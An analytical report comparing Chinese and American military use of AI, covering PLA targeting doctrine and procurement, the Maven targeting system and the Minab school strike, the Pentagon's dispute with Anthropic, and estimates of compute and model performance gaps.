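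The People's Liberation Army (PLA) builds its approach to artificial intelligence on a theory called system destruction warfare. The theory treats a modern military as a system of interdependent parts, which an attacker can paralyse by hitting its communication networks, sensors and command posts. Suppose an American carrier group relied on a few tanker aircraft to keep its fighters in the air. The PLA might gain more by shooting down the tankers than by firing the same missiles at the well-defended carrier. It would have to know where the tankers were, understand how much the group depended on them and strike before they moved.

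The PLA plans a single network that would collect data from all the services and give a central command one picture of the battle. AI would then help at every step of an attack. American planners divide this process into six steps. Probasco and colleagues found requests in PLA procurement notices that show what the software would do at each step.

| Step | What AI would do | Example of a PLA request |
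|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect possible targets in images, radar signals or sound | Pick out submarines from underwater noise |
| Identify | Work out what each object is and where it is | Recognise camouflaged soldiers |
| Track | Combine separate sightings into one path | Merge video of a target from several viewpoints |
| Choose a weapon | Match the target with a unit that can hit it | Connect reconnaissance and supporting fire across domains |
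| Strike | Guide the weapon to the right object | Help missiles tell a target from background clutter |
| Assess the damage | Judge whether to attack again | Measure damage to structures from drone images |

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. Only a few covered damage assessment, which could be a serious weakness. The Department of War expects the PLA to struggle to assess its missile and air strikes quickly enough to order a second attack. A commander who does not know whether a salvo worked must either fire again and perhaps waste missiles, or wait and perhaps let the target escape.

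### Satellites and the value of speed

Satellites supply much of the data for attacks far from the Chinese coast. Adams put China's total at nearly 1,200 satellites in April 2026, including more than 500 with sensors. Over 100 of China's satellites belong to Jilin-1, a group of imaging satellites in low orbit.

The number of satellites with sensors depends on the definition. The Department of War counted more than 359 reconnaissance satellites in January 2024 and said China launched 67 that year, which would make about 426. The same report gives a total of more than 500, so it probably uses a broader definition for that figure. Adams also said "over 500" more than a year later, although China put about 304 satellites of all kinds into orbit in 2025. The rounded figure does not show how fast the number is growing.

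The time between taking an image and firing a missile can matter more than the number of satellites. A warship travelling at 30 knots covers about 56 km in an hour. If the PLA has an hour-old image of the ship and does not know its course, it has to search a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres. If the image is ten minutes old, the circle is about 270 square kilometres. Software that finds ships in images within minutes could help the PLA as much as a large number of extra satellites.

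The PLA is also investing in satellites that detect and track objects automatically. A satellite in low orbit can watch an area only briefly on each pass, so China is adding cameras in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same part of the Earth. Radars on land can probably detect ships and aircraft between the first island chain and the second, which runs through Guam, and drones and patrol ships add detail.

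This data then has to reach the units that will fire. China is building large groups of communications satellites that could carry it to ships and aircraft far from China. One state-owned company, SatNet, had about 127 satellites in orbit by April 2026 and plans to have 400 by 2027.

### From display to trained unit

How far the PLA has deployed AI in its weapons is a state secret, as Reuters noted in an October 2025 investigation. Outsiders rely mainly on equipment China shows in public, procurement records and writing by Chinese military researchers. These sources often cover products at very different stages of development.

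| Stage | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A manufacturer has at least a model or prototype | Autonomous combat aircraft in the 2025 parade |
| Tender | A unit wants a product and has invited bids | Robot dogs that scout together |
| Contract | A supplier has agreed to provide a product | AI hardware from the company Shanxi 100 Trust |
| Delivered system | The armed forces have the product | The WZ-9 drone at a South China Sea airbase |
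| Trained unit | Soldiers can use it in an exercise | A Rocket Force drone unit in October 2024 |

The two examples at the bottom are the furthest along, but they may involve little AI. Observers saw the WZ-9 operating from the airbase only intermittently, and the Department of War called it semi-operational. The Rocket Force unit provided reconnaissance during Joint Sword-2024B, the first time such a unit had done so in an exercise aimed at Taiwan. This is good evidence that the PLA is connecting drones to its missile force, but it does not show whether software or people analysed the drones' images.

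In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would look for threats as a group and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether any company had fulfilled the order. The PLA does have some robot dogs, since state media have published images of armed ones, made by Unitree, in military drills. But the images are not evidence that the robots can scout together, because a soldier can operate a single armed robot by remote control, while a group has to divide up the ground and share what it finds.

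### The 2025 parade and the Sichuan

In September 2025 China held a military parade to mark 80 years since the Second World War ended. It included uncrewed underwater vessels and drones that can fly from aircraft carriers. It also included uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Adams told Congress that the parade mixed weapons already in service with others still in development.

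Analysts who see a drone in a parade can estimate its range and payload from its size and shape, but they can learn almost nothing about its software.

Manufacturers' claims about software are not very reliable either. At an air show in Zhuhai in November 2024, Chinese companies exhibited trucks and aircraft that could launch groups of drones, and a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that could direct drones. The Department of War judged that the AI features were either hopes for the future or modest abilities for narrow tasks. Other uncrewed systems advertised as using AI for navigation and coordination generally needed people to steer them, enter fixed targets in advance or give them detailed instructions. That assessment covers products from 2024, whose software may have improved considerably since.

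China launched the amphibious ship Sichuan in December 2024, according to the US Department of War. Like the carrier Fujian, it has an electromagnetic catapult, which can launch heavier aircraft from a short deck. The Sichuan's drones could therefore carry more fuel or weapons than drones that take off without a catapult.

The ship's value in a war would also depend on how many drones it carried, how quickly the crew could launch and recover them, and whether the drones could keep working under jamming. Observers can't tell any of this from the ship's hull. The drones could also be remotely piloted rather than autonomous.

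### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement notices show what the PLA wants in much more detail. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

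The requests cover every domain. Many are for use at sea, such as software to recognise submarines by their sound or to combine several sensors to identify small underwater objects. Better detection could reduce the American advantage in submarines even if China's own boats did not improve. Another was for a system to control more than 80 airborne systems at once over more than 320 km, which is more than twice the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point.

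Other requests had little to do with weapons. One unit wanted software to predict how political events would develop. Another wanted a system for making deepfakes (realistic but false video and audio) using a library of material in at least ten languages. The PLA considers it part of warfare to shape what an opponent's public and leaders believe, and China has already run disinformation campaigns around Taiwan's elections.

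CSET's figure of 9,000 is based on a broad definition that included data storage, virtual reality equipment and hardware that could run AI, so it is not a count of AI weapons. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the requests they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was testing prototypes. The collection excludes classified purchases.

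The researchers do not know which products worked or whether any unit adopted them. Other analysts would also have trouble checking the findings. The notices are no longer online, and CSET did not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity.

Contracts are stronger evidence than requests. An earlier CSET study examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one award, 338 won more than one, so about 78 per cent won only once. The PLA is drawing on a wide range of suppliers, but many of the single awards may have been small trials that led nowhere.

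### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) reports that dozens of PLA procurement documents called for tools based on DeepSeek's models in the previous six months. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

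The PLA wants to use DeepSeek's models for very different purposes. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek system for translating, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Another document called for DeepSeek in a system to control groups of uncrewed vehicles. A bad order to a group of armed vehicles may be harder to correct than a bad translation, because the vehicles could act on it before anyone has time to review it.

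The number of tenders that mention DeepSeek is a poor measure of how much the PLA uses it. The PLA's procurement platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, so a few dozen are a tiny share. But a unit can download a model without issuing a tender, and a supplier can build one into a product even if the PLA's order didn't name the model.

Some of these requests have led to contracts, most of them won by private companies. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company from a coal-mining region, and much of its revenue appears to come from defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. There is also some evidence of use, though in a design office rather than a combat unit. A senior aircraft designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

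In May 2025 a team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also doubtful, because the planners would have to finish a scenario about every 17 seconds, which is far too fast for careful military planning. The claim also does not cover the quality of the system's assessments.

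### Doubts among Chinese military researchers

Chinese military researchers have also published criticism of these models. Researchers at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy concluded that DeepSeek's R1 model was too big for small drones. A smaller model would fit better, but it reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

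Defence research institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. Their tests were also too small to give much statistical confidence. Other researchers worried that commanders could not see how a model had reached its decision, which would make it harder to supervise the use of lethal force and to hold anyone responsible for mistakes.

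Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were more positive. They reported that DeepSeek matched the accuracy of models in the same class as GPT-4, an American model from 2023, while using about 40 per cent less energy in training. Other Chinese researchers argued that DeepSeek's smaller size would let it run on drones. If so, a drone could keep analysing data after jamming cut its connection to a data centre.

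Both the praise and the criticism should be treated with some caution, because researchers have reasons to praise a Chinese product that the government promotes, and describing a problem can help them get money to solve it. The criticism is more convincing because it runs against the official enthusiasm, but it applies to models from 2025, and newer ones may not have all the same faults.

### Where adoption could be fast

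The PLA's main advantage is that it can take AI from civilian companies, which improve their products much faster than shipyards build destroyers. In February 2025 the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 km/h. By March a PLA unit in Anhui Province was requesting a training system for cyber attacks that would use DeepSeek and other large models.

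Contracts lasting only a few months also let the PLA drop a failed product and try another. But many of its notices require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest companies.

The PLA will probably adopt AI fastest for work such as translation, image analysis and drafting reports. A single unit can start using these tools, and its staff can check the results. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare is much harder to achieve because it requires several services to share data quickly and act on the same picture of the battle.

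### Data, experience and trust

Ships, aircraft and satellites often use different hardware and message formats, so even a simple report about a target may have to be converted before another unit can use it. The PLA has requested software to move data between networks and keep groups of drones connected. In April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had run space, cyber and information operations since 2016, and made a new Information Support Force responsible for its networks.

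The new organisation was probably still settling in when the Department of War assessed it. Adams was more positive in April 2026, saying that the PLA had since shown in several exercises that it could coordinate joint operations. Data sharing may therefore be improving, although it is easier in an exercise than in a war in which the enemy is jamming the network and destroying parts of it.

The PLA has not fought a war for decades, and never with its current equipment and organisation. This matters for AI because developers need realistic data to train and test software, and the PLA has no wartime data of its own on American forces. A program that has learned to recognise American ships from peacetime images could fail when those ships use decoys or turn off their radars. The PLA is trying to learn from the war in Ukraine, and has requested software to translate Ukrainian texts and images.

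Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA lacks confidence in its officers' ability to make decisions and sees AI as a way to compensate. But inexperienced officers are less likely to notice when the software is wrong. China's defence leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control. If they do, AI can speed up decisions, but their quality will still depend partly on the officers.

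### The purges

Many of the people carrying out these reforms have lost their jobs. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has run a long campaign against corruption and disloyalty in the armed forces. Li Shangfu, who had led the equipment-development department, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023. Two years later China announced the removal of nine more military leaders. They included He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and Miao Hua, who had overseen political loyalty and promotions.

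The campaign has reached far down the ranks. According to the Department of War's 2025 report, eight of the 42 military officers chosen for the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022 were under investigation or had already been removed. Senior officers had lost their posts in every regional command, including the one that would direct a war over Taiwan. In the arms industry, at least 26 current and former managers of state-owned suppliers were under investigation or had lost their jobs.

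New leaders may change priorities or cancel their predecessors' projects, which could delay a reform that requires years of cooperation between several services. Corruption can also damage the data that AI depends on. In March 2024, before his own removal, He Weidong criticised poor equipment and false reports to the military leadership. If units exaggerate how many of their missiles or vehicles work, software that uses those reports will recommend attacks that the units cannot carry out.

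The Department of War found it hard to tell how much the purges had slowed the PLA, which was still making progress towards its 2027 goals. Private suppliers could limit the disruption, since the PLA can buy software from them while the state-owned companies are under investigation. The campaign could make the PLA more effective in the long run if it ended the practices that allow corruption, but earlier campaigns did not end them.

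## AI in American military command

American commanders, like the PLA, hope AI will help them understand a battle and act before their opponent can. They have already used it in a major war, which the PLA has not. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a system called Maven helped commanders strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. American missiles also destroyed a school that day.

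### Decision superiority

Paparo's goal is "decision superiority", which means understanding a situation, deciding and acting better and faster than the opponent. In his April 2026 statement to Congress, he presents it as the answer to three changes in warfare. Cheap drones now let even a poor country attack in large numbers, long-range precision missiles are becoming cheaper and more common, and governments increasingly use information and cyber operations to disrupt an opponent's decisions.

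When both sides can buy similar weapons, the side that knows better where to aim them should win. In a hypothetical example, two forces each fire 100 identical missiles, which hit 80 per cent of the time if the target is where the crew expects and otherwise miss. A force with correct positions for 80 of its shots would score 64 hits, while one with correct positions for only 40 would score 32 and need another 100 missiles to catch up.

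Paparo thinks this advantage depends on satellites, data, computing power, software such as AI, and people who use the software. But knowing where targets are is of little use without weapons to hit them, and the United States has used many of its munitions against Iran. Paparo also wants American forces to move first in a crisis while reducing the risk of miscalculation. These aims can conflict, because checking a report takes time.

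### Indo-Pacific Command's AI tools

Paparo told senators in April that his command was speeding up decisions through an "AI-enabled headquarters", according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Indo-Pacific Command* (2026). His written statement names several of the tools.

The command worked with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to develop the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, a prototype that helps plan supplies. Software suits this work because one change to a plan can require many others. If a missile closed a runway on Guam, for example, planners would have to find other airfields for the refuelling aircraft, fuel for those airfields and ships to carry it. A program could compare many plans quickly if it had accurate figures for the fuel at each base.

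The command has also worked with the DIA on two systems, the Authoritative Theater Object Management System (ATOMS) and the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Judging by their names, ATOMS appears to keep an agreed record of ships, aircraft and other objects in the region, and MARS appears to store intelligence for analysts. AI assistants are meant to help staff use the common operating picture, a shared display of friendly and enemy positions. A separate network lets the command exchange data securely with allies. The United States, Japan, Australia and the Philippines also plan their own common operating picture.

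Paparo gives no figures for the speed or accuracy of any of these tools. Since fiscal year 2025, the command has tested new capabilities, including AI, during its exercises and assessed them independently of their developers. Those assessments would be much better evidence than a list of prototypes, but they would still cover only performance in exercises.

### How Maven produces a target

There is far more public evidence about Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the American company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System. Almost all American regional and functional commands now use it, including Indo-Pacific Command, according to *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), a hostile account in Iran's Tehran Times that cites CSIS and Pentagon statements. *America's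 AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes Maven's place in the process that leads to an attack:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports supply the data. Maven combines more than 150 inputs.
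2. Maven helps staff find possible targets and put them in order of priority. It also helps them choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
3. Specialists and lawyers review the proposed targets.
4. A commander decides whether to attack, and a crew launches the weapon.

Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check that it served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

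A final human decision is a strong safeguard only if the person making it can find mistakes. A commander who sees a clear summary may not know that the information behind it is years old. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* also describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system that gives fast, confident answers more than a slow, sceptical colleague.

### The strike on the school in Minab

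On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children, though the exact totals vary between accounts.

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and commercial satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

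Targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school, according to New York Times reporting in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The 2018 images did show signs of a school, so the military's images were probably somewhat older, or analysts missed those signs.

Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that several failures had combined. They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets, and that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. CNN reported that commanders had also bypassed database warnings that target information was out of date, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before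 triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an article by the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Nobody knows whether a review would have caught the mistake, but the teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, information the planners lacked.

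Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is fairly strong, because the false label was in the government's database before it reached Maven. But Maven may still have made the label look more reliable than it was. Palantir has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so the software could have included such a check earlier.

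Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials said in September that the investigation had been almost complete for months. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November 2026. The public explanation therefore still rests largely on anonymous officials. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

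### Claude's role

Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven's toolkit on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Whether Claude played any part in the Minab strike is unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played and that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. His answer suggests that a company can supply a model for military use without knowing which attacks the model supports.

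In November the testing company Vals published an experiment in which it asked several commercial models to mark military targets in satellite photographs of the same site. The photographs, from 2024 and 2025, showed the wall between the school and the base. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

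The experiment does not show that Claude contributed to the strike. Vals also counted any box that covered the school as a failure, so a model that drew one large box around the whole area would have failed even if it had meant only the base. But the result suggests that newer photographs alone would not have reliably fixed the problem if a general-purpose model had examined them. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

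### What "targets per day" measures

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared the first day's list before the war, so the rate does not show how long they reviewed each target. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, or about 430 a day. The figures are good evidence that American forces could plan and carry out a very large number of attacks.

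The number of targets attacked each day is weak evidence of military success. A command post and an empty shed each count as one target, so a force can keep its daily total high by attacking less valuable places. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly used up, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory.

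The total also does not measure accuracy. At a hypothetical error rate of 1 per cent, a force would attack 10 wrong places if it struck 1,000 targets and 130 if it struck 13,000. Faster targeting would therefore lead to more mistakes even if the error rate stayed the same. The rate could also rise, because reviewers with less time are more likely to miss outdated intelligence.

If 60 reviewers each work ten hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they have a total of 36 minutes for each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer all have to check it, each has 12 minutes. Software that doubles the length of the list cuts this to six minutes unless the force adds reviewers. Central Command instead reduced its civilian protection team.

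A commander judging a targeting system would also need to know how old the intelligence behind each target was, how long people spent reviewing the target and what the attack achieved. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, argues that checking the results of attacks matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without those checks, a force cannot tell whether its software is making its attacks better or worse.

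### Why a war over Taiwan would be different

In the opening attack on Iran, planners could choose the date and prepare a list of known sites in advance. In a war over Taiwan, China would probably choose the date, and many of the most important targets would be ships. A building's purpose may change over years, as at Minab, but a ship's reported position can be useless within an hour, so Maven would need a steady supply of new sightings. A long prewar target list would help much less.

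That supply would depend on links that the PLA plans to attack under Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. Paparo warns that adversaries are developing anti-satellite missiles, spacecraft that can threaten satellites, and advanced jammers. He says his command has built systems that keep working under such attacks, but no war has tested them against the PLA. If some of Maven's inputs failed, commanders would have to recognise which parts of the picture were out of date. Decoys could also add false targets to it.

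Iran's forces could still hurt the United States, but they had far less ability to disrupt its planning. In a war with China, American staff might have to choose targets while moving their headquarters or repairing their communications.

In September CNN reported that AI-produced intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military was already moving to force an inspection of the ship when the error was discovered, and one source said the incident could have started a war, according to the news agency Wattan. In a crisis over Taiwan, both sides would have many more ships close together and less time to correct such an error.

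Some of the experience from Iran should still be useful. American crews and planners have practised using Maven in combat, and a large invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would be hard to hide. Maven's record in Iran is most relevant to attacks on fixed sites such as ports, airfields and fuel depots, including those on the Chinese mainland, though striking the mainland would carry a high risk of escalation. The record is much weaker evidence of how well the system could direct missiles at moving warships under jamming.

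### Which commercial models the Pentagon uses

The Pentagon has replaced Claude in Maven since the war began. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on 10 September 2026 that all work on Maven had moved to other models months earlier, as had about 90 per cent of classified work overall (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. These are the impressions of an official in a dispute with Anthropic, and they include no accuracy figures.

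| Where staff use the models | Models or companies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, for sensitive but unclassified work | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Gemini since December 2025, the others since August 2026 |
| Maven | ChatGPT and Grok | in use by September 2026 |
| Secret and more highly classified networks | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX | approved in May 2026, with some contracts then unfinished |

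GenAI.mil is a website meant for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that people use ChatGPT there for work that includes documents for planning, logistics and administration. Access does not guarantee much benefit. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the models to email. This is one person's estimate, but it shows why Paparo lists adoption by people as one of the conditions for decision superiority.

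Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the company's models for "all lawful purposes". In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, allowing it to restrict contractors' use of the company's products. A California court struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

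Two days later Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That statement does not rule out other uses. Breaking Defense reported in May that the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, was using Mythos, another Anthropic model.

OpenAI says its contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits closely resemble Anthropic's, which the Pentagon rejected, so the difference may lie in the exact wording or in who decides whether a use is allowed. Records obtained by Biddle (2026) and reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed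 to Rarely Say No* show that the Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Making a model refuse less often lowers the risk that it blocks a legitimate order in an emergency, but also makes it less likely to stop an unlawful one.

Michael now wants several suppliers so that the Pentagon does not depend on a single company, which could withdraw or fall behind. Using several suppliers also requires more testing, because each model can make different mistakes, and staff who have learned to recognise one model's errors may miss those of its replacement.

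## Chips, computing power and AI models as measures of military strength

Because much military AI comes from civilian companies, analysts often use a country's civilian chips, models, researchers and robots as indicators of its military strength. The United States has many times more computing power than China, but its best models are only a few months ahead. Experts disagree about how much either lead would help in a war.

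### The four indicators

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Analysts usually measure it in "H100 equivalents", after a chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that this unit does not account for memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

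Counting chips would be much more misleading. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China makes 60 per cent of the world's "mainstream chips". ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that such a figure includes the chips in cars and washing machines, and those chips cannot train a leading AI model.

The performance gap is how far one country's models trail the other's on the same tests. Analysts often express it in months because a difference in scores is hard to interpret. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on Arena, which ranks models by the answers people prefer. That lead is weak evidence of which model would be better at planning an air raid.

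Analysts usually measure talent by the number of leading AI researchers, and the result depends on whether they count people by where they come from or where they work. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one six years later. A few prominent people have returned to China, but laboratories there pay roughly one-eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for trying out new ideas.

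China installs more industrial robots (programmable factory machines such as welding arms) than any other country. Paparo told the Senate in April 2026 that China had "key advantages in robotics", which it could use to build cheap weapons in large numbers. Robot installations are only indirect evidence of that ability. They show how far a country has automated its factories, some of which could make drones, but not whether it has the software drones need to find targets under jamming.

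### Compute in China and the United States

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to data centres in the United States and about 10 per cent to those in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. These shares are based on where the chips are, but some of their users are elsewhere. Foreign companies rent chips in the United States, and Chinese companies rent them in South-East Asia.

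China's total is hard to estimate because nobody outside the country knows how many chips its companies smuggle in or rent abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. One researcher added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented ones. The other estimated that running Chinese AI services would take at least 558,000 H100 equivalents, and assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips were in use at any moment. The second method would give 5.6 million if that share were 10 per cent and 1.9 million if it were 30 per cent, so the close agreement between the two estimates could be luck.

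Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million in 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November that Chinese companies rented about 1.2 million H100 equivalents abroad, roughly a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about 6 million. Some of the increase since April is real growth, but ChinaTalk also changed its model in the meantime.

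Combining two of these sources gives a rough American total. If about 1 million of IFP's 4.6 million are abroad, 3.6 million are in China. If those are 10 per cent of the world's compute, the American 72 per cent is about 26 million. This is only a guide to the scale, because the two organisations use different methods. IFP's own comparison, which covers the compute available for training models, puts the American lead at about 16 to one.

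Satellite images can be used to check individual sites. Epoch AI studied a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. It measured the cooling equipment to calculate how much heat this could remove, and from that how much electricity the chips could use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips they were. Its estimate was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent in computing power to 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

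China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese ones for the same power. With the same electricity supply, a Chinese data centre would therefore have about 40 per cent of the compute of an American one.

### Why estimates of the model gap differ

Paparo told senators that the American lead in AI was "tenuous" and amounted to six to 12 months at most. He thought the United States had better language models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing hardware. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure, so outsiders cannot check it, though he may have drawn on classified information.

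Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, made a narrower comparison, between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), while the public can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Raschka used the same version of one index throughout, because its publisher often changes the tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An American closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

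The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the model. It then grew by a day every day, even though neither model had changed. Any such figure depends on the date it is measured and drops suddenly when a Chinese company releases a better model.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the task. Epoch AI combined many kinds of test and found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, it found a gap of six to seven months in October. Barry reached that figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by comparing GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the closed models that had led the field earlier in the year.

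The British government's AI Security Institute found that results vary even within cybersecurity. An earlier Z.ai model was about four months behind frontier models on 70 separate tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and about seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios.

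Test results also depend on whether developers can see the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 sets of tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that companies can train their models, deliberately or by accident, on questions already online.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
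| Paparo, April 2026 | American and Chinese AI in general | 6 to 12 months at most |
| IFP, cited by ServerNews | Leading American and Chinese models | about 6.5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many kinds of test | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, cited by HeadTopics, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed public models, one index | about 3 months |

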